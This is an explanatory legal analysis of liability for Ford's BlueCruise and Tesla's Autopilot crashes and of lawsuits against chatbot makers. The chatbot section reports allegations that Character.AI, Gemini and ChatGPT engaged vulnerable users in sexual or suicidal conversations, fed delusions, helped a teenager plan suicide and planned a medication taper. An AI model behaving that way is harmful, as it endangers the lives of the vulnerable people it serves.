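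The stand-in was three inches taller than the driver, so the match was imperfect. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators couldn't examine the phone itself. The experiment shows she could have used a phone without setting off an alert, and the board thought she probably did.

Stricter monitoring rules already exist. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars for safety, checks for a warning when a driver looks away for three seconds, or when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. Its protocol also covers phones held at the top of the wheel. These are obvious candidates for a reasonable alternative design, but the version the board cites dates from October 2025, and the two Fords were 2022 models. A claimant would therefore have to show that such monitoring was feasible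 when Ford designed them.

### Speed, braking and Ford's explanation

The board praised some of Ford's design choices and faulted others, including a few that played no part in either crash.

| Design choice | NTSB's view | Role in the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free mode works only on approved highways | Praised | Both crashes were on approved highways |
| Camera tracks the driver's gaze | Better than steering torque alone, but poorly implemented | Recorded both drivers as attentive |
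| Driver can switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on | Faulted | None; it was on in both cars |
| BlueCruise can run without the feature that follows speed limits | Faulted | Feature apparently off in Philadelphia |
| That feature allows up to 20 mph over the limit | Faulted | Would have allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph zone |
| Hands-free mode works in work zones with lower limits | Faulted | Philadelphia |
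| Hands-on mode works up to 113 mph | "Clearly excessive" | None |

Emergency braking was switched on in both crashes but did not engage in either. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. The system's confidence in that detection was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and braking requires a 5.

Ford told investigators that it did not expect current radar and camera systems to recognise a stationary vehicle confidently enough to brake at highway speed in the dark. It had also designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. Sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for cars, and braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Ford said its way of balancing these risks was consistent with the industry's.

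This is a reasonable defence of the brakes, and NHTSA accepted a similar one from Tesla in 2017. It is a weaker defence of the whole system, because Ford let people drive hands-free at up to 80 mph, a speed at which it didn't expect the car to stop for a stationary vehicle at night. Ford relied entirely on the driver's attention to prevent those crashes. It could have reduced that reliance by lowering the maximum speed, but this would have made the product less useful and the cars would have held up faster traffic.

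The owner's manual did not explain the gap either. It warned that performance could fall at night, but it also stated that the emergency brakes could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. It did not mention the cruise control's 65 mph cut-off.

From September 2029, a federal standard will require automatic emergency braking in most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and to engage at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that with such a system, the Ford in San Antonio might have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. The calculation assumes that the brakes would have engaged at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph. By one estimate, the lower speed would have cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

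### Designing for a drunk driver

In its statements of probable cause, the board attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. In San Antonio it blamed the driver's distraction, which it traced to overreliance on BlueCruise. It named the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road as contributing factors. In Philadelphia it blamed alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction stemming from "overreliance on and misuse of" the system. The contributing factors were the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to integrate its speed controls properly with BlueCruise. The board left driver monitoring out of both statements, although it criticised the monitoring at length elsewhere in the report.

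Drunk driving is plainly foreseeable in general. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, about 30% of the country's traffic deaths. Under *Wheels*, Ford would have to prove that driving drunk was gross abuse.

Ford could reply that very few people drive drunk, hands-free, probably on the phone and 27 mph over the limit through a work zone at three in the morning. Leventhal accepted that makers need not design for everything a few people will do. But almost any crash sounds freakish when described in enough detail. GM did not need to foresee a particular camper on a particular road, only that owners would overload their trucks. Under the same approach, Ford surely should have expected some drivers to be drunk, some to speed and some to hold a phone.

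It is less clear what Ford should have done about it. Its camera was designed to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication, and a separate drowsiness feature worked only while the driver was steering. In 2021 Congress required NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 on impaired-driving technology in all new cars, but the agency missed the deadline. It asked for comments in January 2024, received more than 18,000 and has set no date for a final rule. The board thinks that touch and breath sensors could go into cars much sooner. But NHTSA has not decided how a car should recognise a drunk driver, so it would be harsh to call Ford's failure to recognise one a defect.

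Some changes would protect people from drunk drivers without detecting alcohol. A tighter speed limit in the work zone would have given the Philadelphia driver more time, and the emergency brakes had done well in tests at around 45 mph. A regulator could therefore ask whether BlueCruise was safe enough for a sober person who speeds and looks at a phone.

Causation is still a problem, because the same driver could have sped through the same work zone just as drunk in a car without BlueCruise. The San Antonio crash is better evidence against the design, because the driver was apparently sober and his lapse was ordinary.

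### How predictable overreliance is

The NTSB collected research suggesting that lapses like his are common. In Mueller and colleagues' (2025) study of everyday driving, people using Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Some of those warnings may have gone to drivers who were holding the wheel lightly. Even so, drivers evidently weren't using the systems as the manuals describe.

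Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three makers. Depending on the maker, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things other than driving. Different brands attract different buyers, which may explain part of the range, but the figures would probably be closer together if human nature were the only cause. The spread suggests that a system's design, and perhaps how its maker sells it, affects how much people misuse it.

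Better automation can make drivers less attentive. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks when using a manufacturer's later system, which steered for longer stretches, than when using its earlier one. This fits NHTSA's reasoning in the Autopilot recall that drivers pay less attention to the road as they come to trust the system.

The board concluded that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either Ford crash, or in the Level 2 crashes it had investigated earlier. The evidence is good for San Antonio, where the driver knew the system well and still looked away, but thin for Philadelphia, where the board could not determine how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise. Neither driver could have learned from the manual that the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car when traveling above 65 mph. The crashes show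 that a general instruction to watch the road is not enough, but they don't show whether a specific warning about stopped vehicles would have helped.

Better cameras will not catch every case either. Victor and colleagues (2018) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel may see a hazard and still not act because they expect the car to. The board therefore wants manufacturers to keep drivers involved in the driving as well as monitor them. One method is to let drivers share the steering and make the lane-keeping slightly less exact, so that they notice its imperfections and stay alert. BlueCruise did let drivers make small steering corrections without switching it off, but the benefit is lost when they drive hands-free.

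### Crashes the maker does not hear about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, a month after it happened. The NTSB had heard about that crash from a state police officer who wanted to know whether the board had experience with BlueCruise.

NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order covers Level 2 crashes that involve a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. It does not require cars to send crash alerts to their manufacturers. Ford's cars sent the company driving data, but the data did not include airbag deployments.

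From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports, about 85% of the total. The next-highest maker filed 99, Ford filed 35, and nine makers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, which accounted for 83% of its reports. More than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had Level 2 features or offered them as an option, so Tesla's share of the reports is far larger than its share of the cars. Differences between the systems may explain some of this, but the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

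This matters for any test that counts failures, such as the one in *Wheels*, because a maker that relies on customers and web forums to learn of crashes may look safer than it is. The order therefore gives makers a reason not to find out about crashes. The board asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notification in new Level 2 cars (H-26-2).

Even when a carmaker knows about a crash, the car may not have recorded what happened. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved nothing. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the module's power, although the car's hazard lights were still flashing when police arrived. In Philadelphia the module saved only the last two seconds before impact, too little to show when the car ahead had swerved away. The European Union requires recorders to cover 30 seconds and include the state of safety systems. US rules require no data on Level 2 systems,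 and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring it.

### Standards or defect findings

The board wants performance standards set in advance. It recommended that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to have driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and alerts drivers soon enough to keep their eyes on the road (H-26-4). It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how makers should combine these systems with emergency braking and speed control (H-26-1). In a press release, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, rejected a "hands off" approach to hands-free driving technology (NTSB, 2026).

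There is a good case for a standard. Under the defect approach, the agency can act only after people crash, and it may then take years to learn whether one maker's design was inadequate. Ford could learn little about how long a glance should reset a timer from a finding about Tesla's steering-torque sensor. A standard would give every maker the same number before the cars go on sale. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, so American regulators would have an existing rule to work from.

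Standards also have weaknesses. The impaired-driving rule is already two years late, and the emergency-braking rule gives makers until 2029. A test also covers only the conditions it specifies. The Mach-E did well in emergency-braking tests by three organisations, but none tested it against a stationary vehicle at more than about 50 mph. A maker could meet a standard like that and still sell a car that drives hands-free into a stopped vehicle at 75 mph. Regulators would still need defect findings for hazards the standard left out, including new kinds of misuse.

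NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise on 25 April 2024. CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise* compared the evaluation to the Autopilot investigation because the agency planned to examine whether BlueCruise kept drivers attentive. In January 2025 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25-001, covering 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*.

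By then NHTSA had shifted part of its attention to the sensors. TFLcar's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Ford’s BlueCruise System* (2025) describes the focus as BlueCruise's ability to detect stationary vehicles. The agency also wanted to evaluate whether drivers could respond to "scenarios that exceed system limitations", according to a passage quoted in Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation*. If an attentive driver could have responded in time, as the NTSB believed of the San Antonio crash, driver monitoring is a more promising basis for a defect finding than the sensors.

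There is much less evidence against Ford than there was against Tesla. NHTSA listed four crashes and three deaths when it opened the analysis. That is about three crashes for every 100,000 cars under investigation, compared with about ten frontal crashes for every 100,000 Teslas in the 2023 recall. The two figures cover different periods, and nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to Ford's better safeguards rather than to crashes that Ford never heard about.

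The latest public step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter to Ford dated 18 June 2025 that still listed four collisions. NHTSA appears not to have announced a recall or closed the case by late 2026, past its 18-month target. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so only a recall would require Ford to fix the cars already on the road.

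## Benavides v. Tesla and the division of fault

NHTSA never had to defend its theory of the Autopilot defect before a judge, but in 2025 a federal jury in Miami heard a similar argument about a single crash. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. The road has two undivided lanes and is mostly unlit. The software limited the cruise control to 45 mph because the road is not a highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

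The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarizes the pretrial evidence. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance he would have covered in about 11 seconds at his speed. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no audible alert and its emergency brakes did not engage.

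In three months of owning the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", each of which should have locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the night of the crash, he had done enough to earn one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not restrict his use of Autopilot in any significant way.

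### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). The plaintiffs made four claims. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the claims of defective design and failure to warn had enough evidence to go to trial.

She dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs had asked her to wait, arguing that it is unsettled whether mistakes in developing AI software are manufacturing or design defects. She replied that plaintiffs still need evidence when the technology is new and complex. The fourth claim, negligent misrepresentation, failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had relied on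 anything Tesla said.

The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective in three ways. Tesla gave its fullest answer to these arguments in the motion it filed on 29 August 2025 to overturn the verdict.

The first alleged defect was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road at all, although the manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. Cadillac's Super Cruise already had the kind of road limit that the NTSB had recommended to Tesla. Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, was restricted by location. It argued that the Cadillac system was not comparable because it was hands-free, and that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver. One car shows that a limit was feasible, but not that every car without one was unreasonably dangerous. Tesla also said its system followed lane markings and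 was not built around maps. That is hard to reconcile with the 45 mph cap, since the software must have had some way to detect that this road was not a highway.

The second was weak driver monitoring. Tesla argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. But he was looking for a phone on the floor at the time, so the same fact supports the plaintiffs' complaint about the monitoring, which NHTSA also made in the recall. Tesla's better argument was that only four cars on sale in 2019 monitored the driver with a camera. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made.

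The third was that the car detected the Tahoe and neither braked nor warned McGee. Tesla had the stronger case here. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and Tesla tested other leading 2019 cars and found none that would have avoided this crash. The detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. Tesla also said that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions.

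### Marketing and warnings

The jury also had to consider what people expected Autopilot to do. A Tesla commercial that predated McGee's purchase said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of it, and one car crashed during filming. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car's radar would detect anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car should not hit it. Two days before McGee's crash, Musk predicted that within about a year, human intervention would make driving less safe.

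No evidence showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. The statements still mattered because the consumer expectations test concerns what an ordinary buyer would expect, regardless of what McGee had heard. Tesla objected that many of the statements were about future cars. Judge Bloom had agreed to exclude clearly aspirational statements, and Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers used some anyway.

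McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at stop signs was his job, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and would stop for a parked car. Many people could probably hold both beliefs, and the combination is dangerous because the second makes a brief lapse in attention seem safe.

This affected the warning claim, where Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as driving without looking. Bloom thought the court should ask instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and given Tesla's publicity, she would not assume that it was. She also held that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to hold the wheel without mentioning that they might otherwise be hurt or killed.

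The manual did repeatedly mention death and injury, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failure to read a warning usually defeats a warning claim. Bloom left the issue to the jury because the plaintiffs' expert said the electronic manual was hard to use, which might make McGee's failure to read it partly Tesla's fault. This was a thin basis for the claim. According to Tesla, McGee testified that he had never read the paper manuals in his other cars either.

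### Whether the driver was the only cause

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, he wasn't looking, and his foot was on the accelerator. About a minute before impact, the screen had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Tesla argued that no car would have stopped when its driver was "telling it to 'go'".

However, the override was only partial. Pressing the accelerator suspended the 45 mph limit, but Autopilot kept steering, and the two sides disputed whether the emergency brakes were still available. A driver whose car stays in its lane while he bends down may not feel that he has taken over from the system.

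The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have reached for a phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Moore also accepted that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. But they argued that Autopilot had made him complacent and that he would probably have paid more attention without it. Cummings had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers do.

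She had a stronger argument in the 2023 recall remedy, which suspends drivers for a week after repeated strikeouts. With his record, McGee would probably have been under suspension that night. He could still have dropped his phone, but he would have known that he had to steer the car. Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes and that each need only be a substantial one, so the jury could decide whether Tesla's design was among them.

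### The verdict in numbers

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence side, called the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The jury first put a value on the plaintiffs' losses without regard to who had caused them. It arrived at $70 million for Angulo, more than the $54 million that the plaintiffs had requested, and $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). The court then multiplied each sum by Tesla's share:

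| Claim | Full loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 | $39,530,000 |
| Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 | $46,900,000 |
| Total | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 | $86,430,000 |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are separate from compensation. These damages concerned only Tesla's conduct, so the court did not reduce them for McGee's fault. The judgment against Tesla was therefore $42,570,000 + $200,000,000 = $242,570,000, the figure given in the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. About 82% of the judgment is punitive. McGee was not a defendant, so the judgment did not order him to pay the $86.43 million in the last column, and Tesla does not have to cover it.

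Because Benavides Leon and Angulo were blameless, McGee's 67% share of the fault limited what Tesla owed them but could not defeat their claims. If McGee had also been injured and had sued Tesla for a $10 million loss, the same division of fault would have given him $3.3 million under pure comparative negligence. In a state that bars recovery by anyone more than 50% at fault, he would have received nothing.

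A recall does not divide fault between the driver and the maker. If the cars have a safety defect, the maker must repair all of them, including those of careless owners. The agency could believe that drivers were mostly to blame for the Autopilot crashes and still seek a recall. The Miami verdict is consistent with that position, since the jury assigned the driver 67% of the responsibility for one crash and still held Tesla liable for the other 33%.

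The verdict is a poorer guide for engineers, though. It requires no change to any car, and the jury did not have to explain its reasoning. Tesla complained that nobody can tell which alleged defect or warning the jurors had in mind. Another jury might have divided the fault 80 to 20 or 50 to 50 on the same facts, because the percentages are a matter of judgment.

### A trial that Tesla won

In October 2023, a California jury found that Tesla bore no blame in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that case had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The victims in the Key Largo crash were third parties, which Marquette noted was new for such a trial.

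Either difference could have affected the result. Jurors may be more willing to blame a crash entirely on alcohol than on a dropped phone, and less willing to compensate someone who chose to use the system than bystanders. The trials also took place in different states and involved different evidence, so the two verdicts do not show that juries have turned against Tesla.

### The appeal and the cap on punishment

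In its August 2025 motion, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued in part that talk of a cover-up over crash data had inflamed the jury, and that Bloom had already rejected the charge of bad faith. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla had repeatedly denied having key evidence, and that a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found it. If the talk of a cover-up did inflame the jury, the verdict is weaker evidence of what the jurors thought of Autopilot's design.

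Bloom denied the motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The punitive damages are the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal. In cases about car design, Florida allows them only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025, a state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because it considered the system state of the art and compliant with industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the evidence before her suggested that Tesla had known of the danger since the NTSB's 2017 recommendations, that another maker had avoided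 it, and that Tesla could have done so too.

Even if punishment is allowed, the parties disagree about how much. Tesla says Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, counted *after* the reduction for the driver's fault. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, and the jury's award would fit easily. Three times Tesla's own share is much less. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the award to the amount of that share. The possible outcomes, if the compensatory damages stand, are:

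| Punitive damages | Amount | Total owed by Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | $200,000,000 | $242,570,000 |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127,710,000 | $170,280,000 |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42,570,000 | $85,140,000 |
| None | $0 | $42,570,000 |

On Tesla's reading, the driver's fault lowers the maker's punitive damages as well as its share of the compensation. If the jury had put Tesla's responsibility at 10%, the three-times cap would have been $38.7 million on that reading. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek.

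Several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to void the verdict or apply the three-times cap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by three other business groups, argued more broadly that Tesla was being punished for adding one safety feature but not more. The groups said manufacturers would respond by leaving such features out.

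That worry is partly justified for emergency braking, which helps in some crashes and does no harm in the rest if it does not activate. It is weaker for Autopilot, because the plaintiffs argued that the feature itself made drivers less attentive. It is fair to expect a maker that gives drivers a new reason to look away to address that risk, although the Chamber is right that the expectation should depend on what was practical in 2019.

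The Eleventh Circuit appears not to have ruled on the appeal by late 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed it as pending in August. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assist systems died in committee on 13 March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit, on confidential terms, over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck at about 70 mph, killing the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and badly injuring his brother. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, so the jury would have considered Musk's promises about self-driving.

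## Chatbot lawsuits and the misuse defence

Chatbot companies argue that a chatbot is not a product and that selling one is a form of speech. Neither argument was made about cars in the car cases. The early chatbot lawsuits have therefore largely been about whether product law applies at all. Judges have said less about misuse, although OpenAI raises it in its answer to the best-known of these suits.

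### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app that uses a large language model to let people chat with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and became deeply attached to one. His parents noticed that he was withdrawing and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

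His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had built language models before starting the company. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). A judge at this stage has to assume the allegations are true, so she decided only whether they would amount to a valid claim if Garcia proved them.

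Florida's strict liability rule covers "products" but does not define the word, giving only examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and that courts do not treat words and ideas as products. It had good authority for the second point, since courts had rejected product claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over the rulebooks for Dungeons & Dragons.

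Conway accepted that rule but applied it to only part of the complaint. She drew on a Florida trial court's decision about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed, so the court treated the app as a product. Garcia objected to the content of the sexual conversations and of what the characters had written about suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from features like these. She wrote that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

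That last step is easy to apply too broadly, because almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot is possible only because of some design choice. A careful lawyer can therefore redescribe most complaints about content as complaints about design. The distinction works best for features like an age check, which one can assess without reading the conversations. It works less well for the stuttering, which is both a design choice and a way of writing dialogue.

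Character Technologies also argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him, like a hospital's with a patient. Conway agreed that the company had never had custody of him. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the risks. Google employees, for example, had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. Misuse played little part in the motion, perhaps because Sewell had used the app for its intended purpose, companionship.

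The ruling on Google matters for any company that supplies a model to others. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Conway wrote that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app and supplied specialised computing that the app needed to run, and Conway let the claim proceed. The rule probably would not cover a company whose published research others copy, but it might cover one that helps a customer build its model into an app.

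In July 2025, Conway denied the defendants' request to appeal immediately, as McWaters and Stubblefield note in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026). Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury heard her case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought lawsuits might instead overrun the AI industry.

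### Product or service

Whether a chatbot is a product or a service matters because strict liability applies only to products, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to show that the provider was careless. OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That description has some merit, because the company runs the model on its own computers, changes it often, and gives each user different answers. But the company also offers the same system to a huge number of people who cannot inspect it, and is best placed to make it safer. Those are among the usual reasons for making manufacturers strictly liable.

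Courts have already split over this question for social media. McWaters and Stubblefield cite a 2023 California ruling that social media platforms are not products but that users could sue for negligence. A federal judge in the same state compared the platforms' individual functions with physical goods and allowed product claims over some of them. In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms, so plaintiffs can evidently win a case about design even if the platform is not classed as a product.

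Under the risk-utility test, there is often little difference between a defective design and a careless one, but whether a claim is labelled product liability or negligence can change who has the burden of proof. Under California's *Barker* rule, the maker has to justify the product's design, whereas in a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove carelessness, which is hard when the company that built a model holds most of the evidence about how it behaves. Several American bills would settle which label applies.

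State law sets other limits. According to a defence-side article on Mondaq, a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because New York product law requires a physical injury. A similar rule would hinder claims by people who say a chatbot made them delusional but who were not physically hurt.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim because its characters' lines are speech that users have a right to receive. In its motion, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared Garcia's suit to earlier suits over music, films, television and video games, all of which were dismissed. In an article, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found a "mountain" of precedent for this argument, including cases in which plaintiffs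 blamed a minor's suicide on speech.

Garcia's lawyers answered that the First Amendment protects human expression. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, they called the model an "unpredictable, non-determinative system" and likened it to a parrot that generates responses without understanding them.

Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike. She found more helpful a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett of the US Supreme Court asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

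The free-speech group FIRE, on its page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, called Conway's analysis cursory, and the criticism has some merit. If the right belongs to the reader, it is not obvious why the author's state of mind should matter, since a person can learn from a paragraph or be moved by it regardless of who or what produced it.

Even so, treating the output as speech would not end every case, since fraud and defamation law already punishes some speech. The remedy is the harder problem. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes restricts nobody's expression. Some chatbot safeguards, such as age checks and session limits, come fairly close to that, though even these restrict access to speech. But a rule that the model must steer away from conversations about suicide depends on their content. Many of the most useful alternative designs will probably be of this kind, and they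 are the ones a company can most easily attack as regulation of content.

Google has made this argument in a suit over its chatbot Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide at 36, and his father alleges that Gemini drew his son into escalating delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the father's claims mention design but are really about the chatbot's output (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026).

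A newer case would test Conway's distinction more severely. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to taper off the medication keeping her alive. If the allegation is true, the danger came from the advice itself. Her parents could argue that the design defect was letting the model give such advice at all, but a court that applied Conway's exclusion of "ideas or expressions" strictly might not accept that argument.

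Section 230, a 1996 law, offers a separate defence. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that *someone else* provided, which is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. A chatbot company could argue that its model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompts. Plaintiffs can reply that no other person wrote the sentence in question, and that the law does not protect a company that helped to create the content. The law's wording seems to favour the plaintiffs. Even if Section 230 applied, it might not help the company much because, according to Mondaq, courts have separated claims about publishing from claims about a platform's own design choices or failure to warn.

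The two defences are also hard to combine, because the more firmly a company insists that a chatbot's output is its own protected expression, the harder it is to argue that somebody else provided it. Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech. But the problem could return in defamation cases, where the plaintiff wants the court to treat the output as the company's statement. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim against Google over false accusations that its earlier chatbot, Bard, had allegedly made about him (Claims Journal, 2026).

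### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for homework and later began to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

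One alleged defect is that OpenAI built GPT-4o to act like a friend who was always available and never judged Adam, which encouraged him to depend on it. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, which summarised the complaint, the family says OpenAI launched these features knowing that, without guardrails, they would endanger minors and other vulnerable people. Another alleged defect is that the company could detect a crisis but did not act on what it detected. Its monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, while ChatGPT brought up the subject 1,275 times.

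The family also proposes a reasonable alternative design. They say OpenAI's software already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have used similar blocks for self-harm. This resembles the argument that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot using road data the car already had. The copyright blocks show that blocking was technically possible, but not that it was safer. Abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress might harm them, a risk that doesn't arise when the software refuses to reproduce song lyrics. A jury applying the risk-utility test would need evidence about how self-harm blocks affect people, and about milder measures such as bringing in a human reviewer or alerting a parent.

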